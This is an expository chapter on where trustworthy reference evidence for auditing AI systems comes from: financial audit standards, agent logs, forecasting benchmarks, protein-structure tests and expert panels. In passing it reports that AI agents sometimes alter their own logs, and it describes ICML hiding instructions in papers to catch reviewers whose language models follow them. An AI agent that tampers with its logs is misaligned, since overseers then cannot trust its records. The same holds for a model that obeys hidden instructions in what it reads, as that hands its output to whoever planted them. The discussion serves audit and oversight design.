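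Where a record came from is a separate question from where copies of it went afterwards. People confuse these questions when they make the common objection that the audited system has probably seen the record.

Suppose a company's accountants add up its invoices and report 2019 revenue of $412 million in a filing. Dozens of investment sites copy the figure, and it enters the shared corpus. An AI system later gives the same figure for the company's 2019 revenue. The filing is still a good reference for checking that claim, because the accountants got the number from invoices, not the web. The claim is correct, so an auditor should pass it even if the system memorised the figure.

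But if the tester wanted to know whether the system can work out revenue from a set of accounts, the result is useless, because the system may have remembered the answer. This problem, called test contamination, invalidates a test of ability but doesn't make the reference wrong.

MIMIC-III is public, so Llama might have seen some of it in training. The nurses' entries would still show why staff intubated the man, but the test might then overstate how well VeriFact would work on another hospital's files. Chung and colleagues expect similar performance on private records, but they didn't test any.

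Memorisation harms an audit where the record is wrong. Suppose 2 of the 100 figures in a filing are misprints. A system that has never seen the filing is unlikely to produce the same misprints, so its answers will differ from the record, and anyone who investigates may find the mistakes. A system that memorised the filing will repeat both misprints and pass. The filing keeps its independence of origin but loses some independence of error. This matters a lot for records with many mistakes, such as the Dutch death certificates, but little for a register with very few.

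Records can lose independence of origin too. If hospitals let language models draft their notes, VeriFact will be checking one model's summary against another model's notes. An auditor would then need to know which entries staff wrote themselves.

### Why the open web is a weak register

Unlike a verified record, a web page often doesn't show who established a fact or how. Web pages also copy one another. Suppose 50 pages give the same opening date for a bridge, all copied from one encyclopedia article. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so the formula for the effective number of votes gives 50/(1 + 49 × 1), or one vote.

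Sourcing can also become circular. A language model invents a date, somebody publishes it, and a second site copies it. An auditing model that searches the web then finds two pages that support the date, and later models may learn it in training.

Machine-written text is now common enough for this to be a practical concern. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimate that about 24% of the pages that web crawlers could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 over the previous two years.

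*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, puts the figure much lower, at 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages that one detection program flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and corrected for missed and wrongly flagged pages. The restriction to English pages can't explain the lower figure, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release.

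Neither study measured accuracy, and a machine-written page may well be correct. But if a language model wrote the page from what it learned in training, the page is not an independent source and adds little to what the auditing model has already learned.

Some parts of the web contain less AI-written text than others. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on about 1% of .gov and .edu pages, compared with around 10% of .com pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate 11.6% for the sites that other important sites link to most, and 27.5% for the least connected, which include small businesses and personal pages. A government site is therefore a better source than a small business's blog, but tracing a claim to the original record and checking it there is better still.

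### How financial auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors have a similar problem, because the company they are auditing holds most of the records and wants a clean result. The US rules on evidence are in *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The standard ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, evidence auditors obtain themselves above evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents above copies. Auditors can give more weight to the company's own records if it has effective controls over them, but asking its staff is never enough on its own.

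The strongest routine method is external confirmation, in which the auditor asks an outsider, such as a bank, about the company's account. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses which items to confirm, sends the request directly to the bank and receives the reply directly from it. If a go-between carries the messages, the company must not be able to override the go-between's safeguards.

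The wording of the request matters too. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 505* (2011), New Zealand's version of the international standard on confirmations, warns that a bank may agree with a stated balance without looking it up. Auditors can avoid this by leaving the amount blank for the bank to fill in, but fewer recipients reply because this takes more effort. A "negative" request, which asks for a reply only if the figure is wrong, is much weaker. The auditor also hears nothing if nobody opens the letter, so silence alone is not a substantive check.

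When a confirmation request gets no reply, the PCAOB tells auditors to follow up and then look for other evidence. To verify money that a customer supposedly owes, they might examine the shipping documents or check whether the customer later paid.

Companies often give auditors documents they received from outsiders. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, US auditors must find out where such electronic information came from and how the company handled it. They must also test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that would have prevented changes. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) relaxes the testing requirement where there is no more than a remote possibility that changes made the information unreliable.

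The IAASB, which writes the international auditing standards, is also revising its rules on audit evidence. Its proposed new standard is open for comment until 15 December 2026, according to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standards board, the AUASB, explains that auditors would have to evaluate how reliable information is, rather than only consider it as they do now. The proposals also delete a passage about accepting records and documents as genuine.

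### Logs that a developer keeps

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a research survey, explains that agents' logs come from code developers attach to the running software, such as wrappers around the agent's tools. In financial auditing terms, an agent's log is therefore a record the client produced about itself.

Suppose an AI agent reports that it refunded a customer £400 on 3 March. The PCAOB didn't write its rules for AI agents, but they suggest a ranking of the evidence, from weakest to strongest:

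| Evidence of the refund | Who could have altered it | Equivalent in a financial audit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The agent | Asking the company's staff |
| The developer's log of the agent's actions | The developer, and the agent if it can reach the log | A record the company produced |
| A bank statement that the developer forwards | The developer | An outsider's document that arrives through the company |
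| A payment record that the bank sends to the auditor | Neither | External confirmation |

An auditor can use the equivalent of a blank form here too, by asking the bank to list every payment from the account on 3 March instead of asking whether it paid out £400. The list would also show any payments that the agent didn't report.

Agents sometimes alter their own logs, as in the incident that Wijk and colleagues investigated. Developers can make a log tamper-evident, for example by storing with each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing an earlier entry causes a mismatch. This doesn't detect entries that were false when first written. Many of an agent's actions also leave no outside record, because they take place entirely on the developer's computers. For those actions, the best available evidence may be a log that a separate program writes and the agent can't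 access, along with a test of whether the agent is blocked from it.

Even an accurate, unaltered log may not answer the auditor's question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives the example of a firm with two agents, one allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and the other allowed to send messages to the firm's traders. The log shows that the first agent read the documents, that the second then sent a message, and that both had permission. It does not show whether confidential information reached the traders, which is what the auditor wants to know.

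If the log would be identical whether the message contained details of the deal or the lunch menu, no method of reading it can determine which was sent. According to Janssen, the log would need labels for the confidential documents and for the recipients who must not see them, and it would need to show whether the message drew on what the first agent had read. Similarly, a log may show that an agent took an action without showing whether anyone had the authority and time to stop it.

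Janssen applies this to the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The logging requirement doesn't explicitly include such labels or links, so a company could comply with it and still be unable to show whether the barrier between its agents had held.

The argument is nearly true by definition, since Janssen starts from a log that lacks the information needed to answer the question. How much it matters depends on what companies' logs contain, and Janssen acknowledges that the point would be trivial if they already include the labels and links. Janssen has planned an experiment that would give one panel of experts plain logs, a second panel logs that show what came from what, and a third panel logs that also include the labels, but has not yet reported results. Adding labels and links also doesn't make a log accurate, because a developer can mislabel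 a confidential document as easily as it can leave the label off.

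## Outcomes and measurements made after the model has answered

Developers can't train a model on a record of something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose several models predict in May who will win an election in November. The vote count doesn't depend on their predictions. If they all learned from the same articles that one candidate couldn't lose, they will all predict that candidate will win, and a defeat will show that they were wrong.

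*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Comparing the models only with one another would not have revealed this, because they all erred in the same direction.

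Spiro also found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and concluded that they behave like one forecaster with some noise. This correlation is less alarming than it looks, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so any two models' errors on a question contain the same outcome. If two forecasters independently picked random probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen half the time, the outcome would have a variance of 0.25 and each forecast would add 0.04. Their errors would therefore have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86.

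### Fixing the answer before the event

Some of Spiro's questions had resolved years before the models saw them, and Spiro flagged 27.1% because their answers had probably leaked into training. Researchers often test forecasts on past events, a method called backtesting, because it gives results at once. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why backtesting is hard to do safely.

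One problem is that a model's training data may include information about events after its stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit by October. Search tools can also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

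Even the choice of question can reveal the answer. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if she had died. A model given a 2025 test date can therefore infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another.

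The safest remedy is to collect the model's answers before the event and store them where the developer can't change them. A tester who has to backtest should use events from after the model's release date, and only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of scoring.

### Forecasting questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark made up only of questions about events that have not happened yet. Every two weeks, 1,000 questions are released, and teams have 24 hours to submit their models' probabilities. Some questions come from prediction platforms. A program generates others from regularly updated datasets, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Each night, the program checks which questions have resolved and updates the scores.

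ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event it is

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) provides real forecasts from superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and from Polymarket, a betting market whose prices serve as probabilities. These are the probabilities each gave to a Democratic win on the day before the election. Democrats won all three races.

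| Race | Superforecasters | Brier score | Polymarket | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 0.48² = 0.230 | 43% | 0.57² = 0.325 |
| Ohio | 85% | 0.15² = 0.023 | 74% | 0.26² = 0.068 |
| Michigan | 84% | 0.16² = 0.026 | 75% | 0.25² = 0.063 |
| Average | | 0.093 | | 0.152 |

The superforecasters, whose forecasts Good Judgment sells, had a much larger lead in these three races than over 16 races, where the scores were 0.086 and 0.101. Those scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. A Republican win there would change them to 0.108 and 0.130, so a single race could move either average by more than the gap between them.

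The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is q, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best strategy is to report f = q. An auditor can score an auditing model the same way if the model gives, for each of the audited system's predictions, a probability that the prediction is right.

When Karger and colleagues launched ForecastBench in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. In July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting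 Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

Metaculus runs a separate contest with a new human team each season. In summer 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points.

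ForecastBench's comparison with humans is less reliable than its scores for the AI systems. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their performance to newer questions. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally do better in teams, and that they rarely updated their forecasts. The outcomes of the events still show how accurate the AI systems were, whatever the right human baseline is.

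### Predictions tested in the laboratory

In biology, the later event can be a measurement. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested predictions of proteins' three-dimensional shapes every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have not yet made public. The organisers publish only each protein's amino acid sequence, and research groups submit their predicted shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratories' structures. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the parts they assess.

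*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 2024 round, in which 110 groups used 200 methods on 101 targets. The best predictions for single proteins were about as close to the measured shape as experimental error allows. Almost all predictions were poor for RNA molecules with no known relative to copy from. One RNA molecule contained six base pairs of an unusual type, and even the closest prediction had none of them.

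Most of the methods were at least partly built on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, so agreement among them would have been little evidence that they were correct. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason for the RNA failures is that the public database contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. If they are right, the methods shared an error caused by gaps in the training data.

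CASP also tests methods that do the job of an auditing model. In 2024, groups received about 8,040 predicted structures per target and had to pick out the most accurate. For single proteins, the best outside methods typically chose a structure about 0.05 points worse than the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing by the confidence scores of AlphaFold2, the system being audited, typically lost only about 0.02 points. Measuring these losses required structures determined in the laboratory.

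For the surfaces where proteins join, a simple rule that favoured structures resembling the others slightly outperformed the best outside method. Experiments were again needed to show that agreement was useful there. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin ranked first in the 2026 round at estimating accuracy for protein complexes and nucleic acids.

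Measurements can also be wrong. In 2024, the predictions helped an assessor suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures. But a blurred microscope image is unlikely to cause the same mistake as a gap in a model's training data.

Laboratories can also test new scientific hypotheses, although usually only a few of them. *Hakken* (2026) describes an AI system that predicts undiscovered biomedical relationships. Its developers filtered the predictions down to almost 3,000, and experts chose three of these, each with a confidence above 0.8, for an independent laboratory to test. Three results provide little evidence about the other predictions. A system with a true success rate of only 37% would get all three right one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The three were also among the system's most confident predictions. Testing a random sample, including some low-confidence predictions,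 would be more informative about the system as a whole.

A hypothesis also has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. *When AI Does Science* (2025) applies this rule to three radiation-biology hypotheses from KOSMOS, an AI system for scientific research. Its tests include simulations of the results expected from chance alone.

### Patients, crashes and the number of cases

Follow-up works similarly for systems already in use. Say an AI system reads breast scans and an auditing model checks its reports. The hospital stores both verdicts with the date, waits two years and looks up which patients have since been diagnosed with cancer.

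The hospital has to choose the waiting period in advance. If it is too short, slow-growing tumours that the system missed won't have been found yet. If it is too long, the hospital will count tumours that developed after the scan as the system's errors. Crashes are an even less reliable measure of whether a driverless car made the right decision, because a car can run a red light and hit nobody. One good outcome therefore proves little, so an auditor needs many cases.

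The number needed to estimate a success rate p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a success rate of 80% to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 resolved cases. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take about 984.

When faults are rare, measuring them requires many more cases. If the auditing model catches 80% of missed cancers, the hospital needs 246 missed cancers to measure that rate to within five points. If the system misses a cancer in 2% of scans, the hospital would have to follow about 12,300 patients. Estimating a crash rate to within about 20% takes roughly 96 crashes. At one injury crash per million miles, that means 96 million miles of driving, during which the developer may have replaced the software several times.

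The cases also have to be independent. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could bet on one side of an evenly matched election and adjust its answers to every related question to fit. Half the time it would score very well on all of them, but only because it guessed one event correctly. An auditor can supplement a few outcomes with many model verdicts, but still needs enough outcomes to measure the model's errors.

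### Delay

Forecasts on ForecastBench's dataset questions cover periods from seven days to ten years. The longest forecasts from 2024 won't resolve until 2034, when the models that made them will be long obsolete. New systems appear on the main leaderboard after 50 days and on a preliminary one after about ten days. Early results can be unstable. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one was still above it in April.

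Short-term questions reduce the wait for outcomes, but they don't show whether a system can predict events years ahead. ForecastBench also scores unresolved platform questions against the latest crowd forecast, which is a human opinion rather than an outcome. A system can do well on these questions by copying that forecast. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

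Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had beaten the market price they were given. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had. Without the correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no real advantage would appear to have one at the usual 5% threshold.

The crowd could also start copying the models. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no significant effect, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

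### Questions that resolve cleanly

Testers prefer questions with clear answers. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's platform questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Testers can check both against sports and climate databases. It is harder to determine whether a new trade policy has damaged an alliance, and a model that scores well on football and weather questions may not predict that kind of outcome well.

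Writing questions from news reports creates a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are similarly overspecific, and even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

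Testers can reduce both biases by having the people who will use the forecasts choose the questions in advance. They should also write down how each question will be resolved and report how many never were. Some claims have no later outcome to check. For example, if an agent altered a log last Tuesday, later events may never reveal it.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can change the outcome later used to check it. This can happen in medicine and markets, but not in protein folding. For example, an AI system might warn a hospital that 100 patients are likely to develop sepsis, when 60 of them would do so without treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent 45 cases, only 15 patients fall ill, and the warnings appear to have been right 15% of the time instead of 60%. An auditing model that had correctly approved the warnings would also appear less accurate than it was.

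The hospital could first store the system's warnings without showing them to doctors, who would treat patients as usual. Once the system is in use, the hospital could show the warnings for a random half of patients and compare the two groups. This randomization is ethical only while doctors don't know whether the warnings help.

### Outcomes seen only for some cases

A judge deciding on bail releases some defendants and jails the rest. Only those released can commit a new offence before trial, so nobody learns whether the jailed defendants would have done so. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

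Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of those released (20%) reoffend. An AI system would have released 650 of the same people, of whom 117 reoffended, and 100 whom the judge jailed. The system's reoffending rate would be 15.6% (117/750) if none of those 100 reoffended and 28.9% (217/750) if all of them did. The observed outcomes therefore can't establish whether the system is better or worse than the judge.

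Releasing defendants at random would fill the gap, but few courts would agree to it. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can use the differences between judges instead. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 900 while the stricter one releases 700. The researchers have the AI system pick the 200 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900, whom it would jail, leaving 700 released. They know what happened to all 700 in each group, so they can compare the two reoffending rates. Even then, they usually know only who was arrested again, which also depends on where the police were looking.

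Conditional forecasts have the same gap. Alexander's example is a forecast of how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party will win, so nobody will see what would have happened under the other.

An audit can itself cause this problem if staff investigate only the items that the auditing model flags, because they will find its false alarms but never its misses. The simple remedy in this case is to investigate a random sample of the items it passed as well.

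## Panels of human judges

An auditor can ask a panel of people to judge questions that no record or later outcome can settle, such as whether a chatbot gave a suicidal user an appropriate reply or which of two research proposals was better. The panel's verdicts are independent in origin as long as its members reach them without AI. Their errors are less certain to be independent, because experts can share misconceptions with each other and with the models they are judging.

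### How a panel reaches a verdict

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians grade five language models' answers to German medical exam questions. The physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise, and they never discussed the answers. All ten graded the answers to 200 questions. For another 3,600 questions, two physicians graded each set of answers separately, and the tenth physician added a vote if any answer lacked a majority. The majority verdict became the reference, and only 2.0% of the 19,000 answers ended up without one.

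The choice of panel members affects how strongly their agreement supports their answer. Physicians who trained at the same hospital will probably agree more often than physicians who didn't, but they may also have learned the same mistakes there.

Members should vote without knowing which system produced an item, what the auditing model said about it or how their colleagues voted. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas. The researchers removed the systems' names but left each idea in its original format, so an expert familiar with the systems might have recognised which one produced it.

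Philipp and colleagues showed their physicians the answer on the flashcard that each question came from. This probably saved time and raised agreement, but if a card was wrong, all ten physicians may have accepted its answer. Many German medical students use these cards, so the shared corpus could contain the same mistakes.

Discussion can correct a judge's misreading, but it also lets a confident judge talk the others into a mistake. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) limits this problem when measuring agreement. Four AI safety researchers scored each group of AI-written research proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The paper compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, whom that researcher hadn't talked to, so persuading a partner of something false would not have counted as agreement.

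*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how well AI models handle physical risks, calculates agreement from its two experts' first votes. The experts later resolved all their disagreements, so their final labels would have shown perfect agreement.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects two judges' agreement for chance, using the same formula as the κ for pairs of models:

κ = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

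Here the chance match is the share of items on which the judges would agree if each gave out the same number of "correct" and "incorrect" marks but at random. Suppose two physicians grade 100 answers:

| | B marks correct | B marks incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks correct | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| A marks incorrect | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers. By chance, both would mark an answer correct 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time and incorrect 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time, so they would agree 50% of the time. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

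The same raw agreement is less impressive when nearly all the answers are wrong. Suppose each physician marks 15 of the 100 answers correct, and they have 5 of those in common. They still agree on 80 answers, but chance would give 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.22.

On average, a pair of physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study agreed on 84.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.612. The average kappa between each physician and the majority of the other nine was 0.709. The best auditing model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the majority of all ten.

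These comparisons left out abstentions. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never abstained. The physicians' kappa therefore covers only the answers they felt able to judge, which makes the model's result a bit more impressive. But an auditor using a model that never abstains gets no warning about which answers it can't judge.

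Kappa measures how much judges agree beyond chance, so it can be high even when they are wrong. If two physicians learned the same outdated dose, they will both mark answers that repeat it as correct, and their kappa will go up.

### How far experts agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In each of 29,511 cases, physicians judged whether an AI system's reply to a health question met a particular criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all judgements were passes, two physicians who voted at random at that rate would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time. That implies a kappa of roughly 1 − 0.225/0.354, or 0.36, which is much lower than in the German study, where the physicians were shown an answer.

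Little of the disagreement came from some physicians grading more strictly than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria explained 15.8% of the variation, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or left out context, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases in which the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself. An organiser could therefore probably avoid some disagreements by writing fuller questions. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreements would remain.

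Three psychiatrists agreed little in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, they rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written each reply. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor.

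The lowest figure was for how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 and explained in an interview that a reply deserved a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A second was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4.

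Jafari and colleagues trace such gaps to three clinical philosophies. One psychiatrist looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another asked whether the reply would lead the user to seek help, and the third stressed the user's culture and circumstances. The psychiatrists disagreed more on replies about suicide and self-harm than on replies about ADHD.

The correlations somewhat overstate the disagreement. Ratings were typically about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average. If most replies were of similar quality, even gaps that small would produce a low correlation. The study also had only one psychiatrist per philosophy, so its results can't show whether the psychiatrists disagreed because of their schools of thought or their personal habits.

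Research proposals are also hard to judge. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time before discussion, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% on preferences held with strong confidence. The increase reflects both the discussion and the exclusion of less confident preferences. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points, and estimated agreement on these pairs is 77%. The best model, Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs.

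Baig and colleagues got a more reliable reference by removing the close calls, but an auditing model's score on the remaining pairs is weak evidence of how it would handle those they removed.

The three experts' scores in *InsightPro* had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. This suggests that Astra ranks ideas about as well as a single expert. If each expert's score is a shared judgement plus independent noise, a judge that matched the shared judgement perfectly would have a correlation of √0.57, or about 0.75, with each expert. Astra also generated the ideas, and the correlation would not show whether it scored them all too generously.

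### When a senior panel re-examines the case

If a panel and several models disagree, either side could be wrong. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, using cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases, with the two members working separately and then together, and their agreed diagnoses became the reference. Ten language models diagnosed the same patients from their notes, test results and scans.

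The researchers then picked the 20 cases in which the panels and the models' consensus differed most, and the two most senior panels diagnosed these patients again. With the senior panels' diagnoses as the reference, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists. On a scale from 1 to 5, the doctors who had treated the patients averaged 2.25, the specialists 2.57, the models 2.93 and the best model, GPT-5.1, 3.29. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each had an estimated probability of over 97% of being truly better than the specialists on such cases.

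Bassett and colleagues report average scores, not the number of cases each side got right. On average, the models were closer to the senior panels' diagnoses, but even the best model was often far from a full match. Some correct diagnoses were probably scored as errors against the original reference.

The senior panels could see the models' diagnoses as well as the specialists', so the models could have influenced the panels' judgments. It would have been safer for the seniors to record their own diagnosis first. Three of the ten language models under test did the scoring. Bassett and colleagues found no sign that these models favoured their own diagnoses.

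The result also doesn't mean that the models were better than the specialists across all 300 cases. Choosing the largest disagreements is a good way to find a panel's mistakes, so the specialists probably did better on the other 280. But it can't find mistakes that the specialists and the models shared, because cases where they agreed never reached the senior panels.

### Panel members who consult AI

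A panel also loses its independence if its members ask a language model for their judgments. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment on reviewers' use of AI that ICML, a large machine learning conference, ran in 2026. One policy banned language models entirely, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the papers.

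The policy made almost no difference to the results. Papers under the ban averaged 3.31 out of 6 and had an acceptance rate of 27.0%, compared with 3.32 and 26.5% under the permissive policy. Reviews were about 7% longer when reviewers could use AI.

Many reviewers broke the rules, which makes this result less reassuring. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a prohibited way. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, an AI-text detector classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy.

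The experiment therefore compared two groups that both used AI, one somewhat more than the other. When reviewers from both groups scored the same papers, the average difference was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.07 points. If the policy changed AI use in only 13% of reviews, as the detector suggests, the effect on those reviews could still have been as large as half a point.

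Average scores can also hide a loss of independence. Suppose two reviewers would have given a paper a 2 and a 4, but both give it a 3 after consulting the same model. The average is still 3, but the second review no longer adds anything. Kim, Deng and colleagues' main comparisons would not detect this, because they cover average scores and decisions rather than agreement between reviewers.

For an audit, the worst case is that panel members consult the auditing model itself, or one that makes similar mistakes. Suppose each member of a three-person panel has a 22.5% chance of copying the same model's verdict. At least two of them will do so on

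3 × 0.225² × 0.775 + 0.225³ = 12.9%

of items. On those items, the gold label is the model's own verdict, and the human panel has no influence on it. The reviewers' actual use was milder than this, as they mostly used AI to edit text and understand papers.

Catching reviewers who use AI is difficult. ICML hid instructions in the papers under review, telling any language model that read them to include two specific phrases in its output. This flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, while 22.5% of reviewers admitted using AI. The method only catches reviewers who upload the whole file and paste the model's output into their review.

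Annotators who are paid per item have a further incentive to use AI, because they can earn more by working faster. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 employees in which about half reported using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. An organiser can reduce the temptation by having panel members work on computers without access to AI, or by paying them for their time instead of per item.

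### Is disagreement noise or information?

When panel members disagree, the usual practice is to take the majority or the average. This works well if the members are all looking for the same answer and miss it for different reasons. If three members are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time.

Some of the evidence fits this view. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal. Recording such mistakes as differences of opinion would give partial credit to an AI system that made the same mistake. The HealthBench physicians disagreed more when information was missing, but not when the medicine itself was uncertain, where one would expect several defensible answers. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies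 repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Keeping every verdict is most justified when experts disagree for reasons they can defend. The two psychiatrists who disagreed about AI disclaimers would probably give the same marks if asked again. Adding a hundred more psychiatrists would not settle the question, because the average would depend on how many the organiser had recruited who held each view. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend methods that preserve disagreement.

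A majority label also hides how close the vote was. If six of ten physicians accept an answer, the label is the same as if all ten had. An auditing model that agrees with the other four then appears as wrong as one that contradicts the whole panel.

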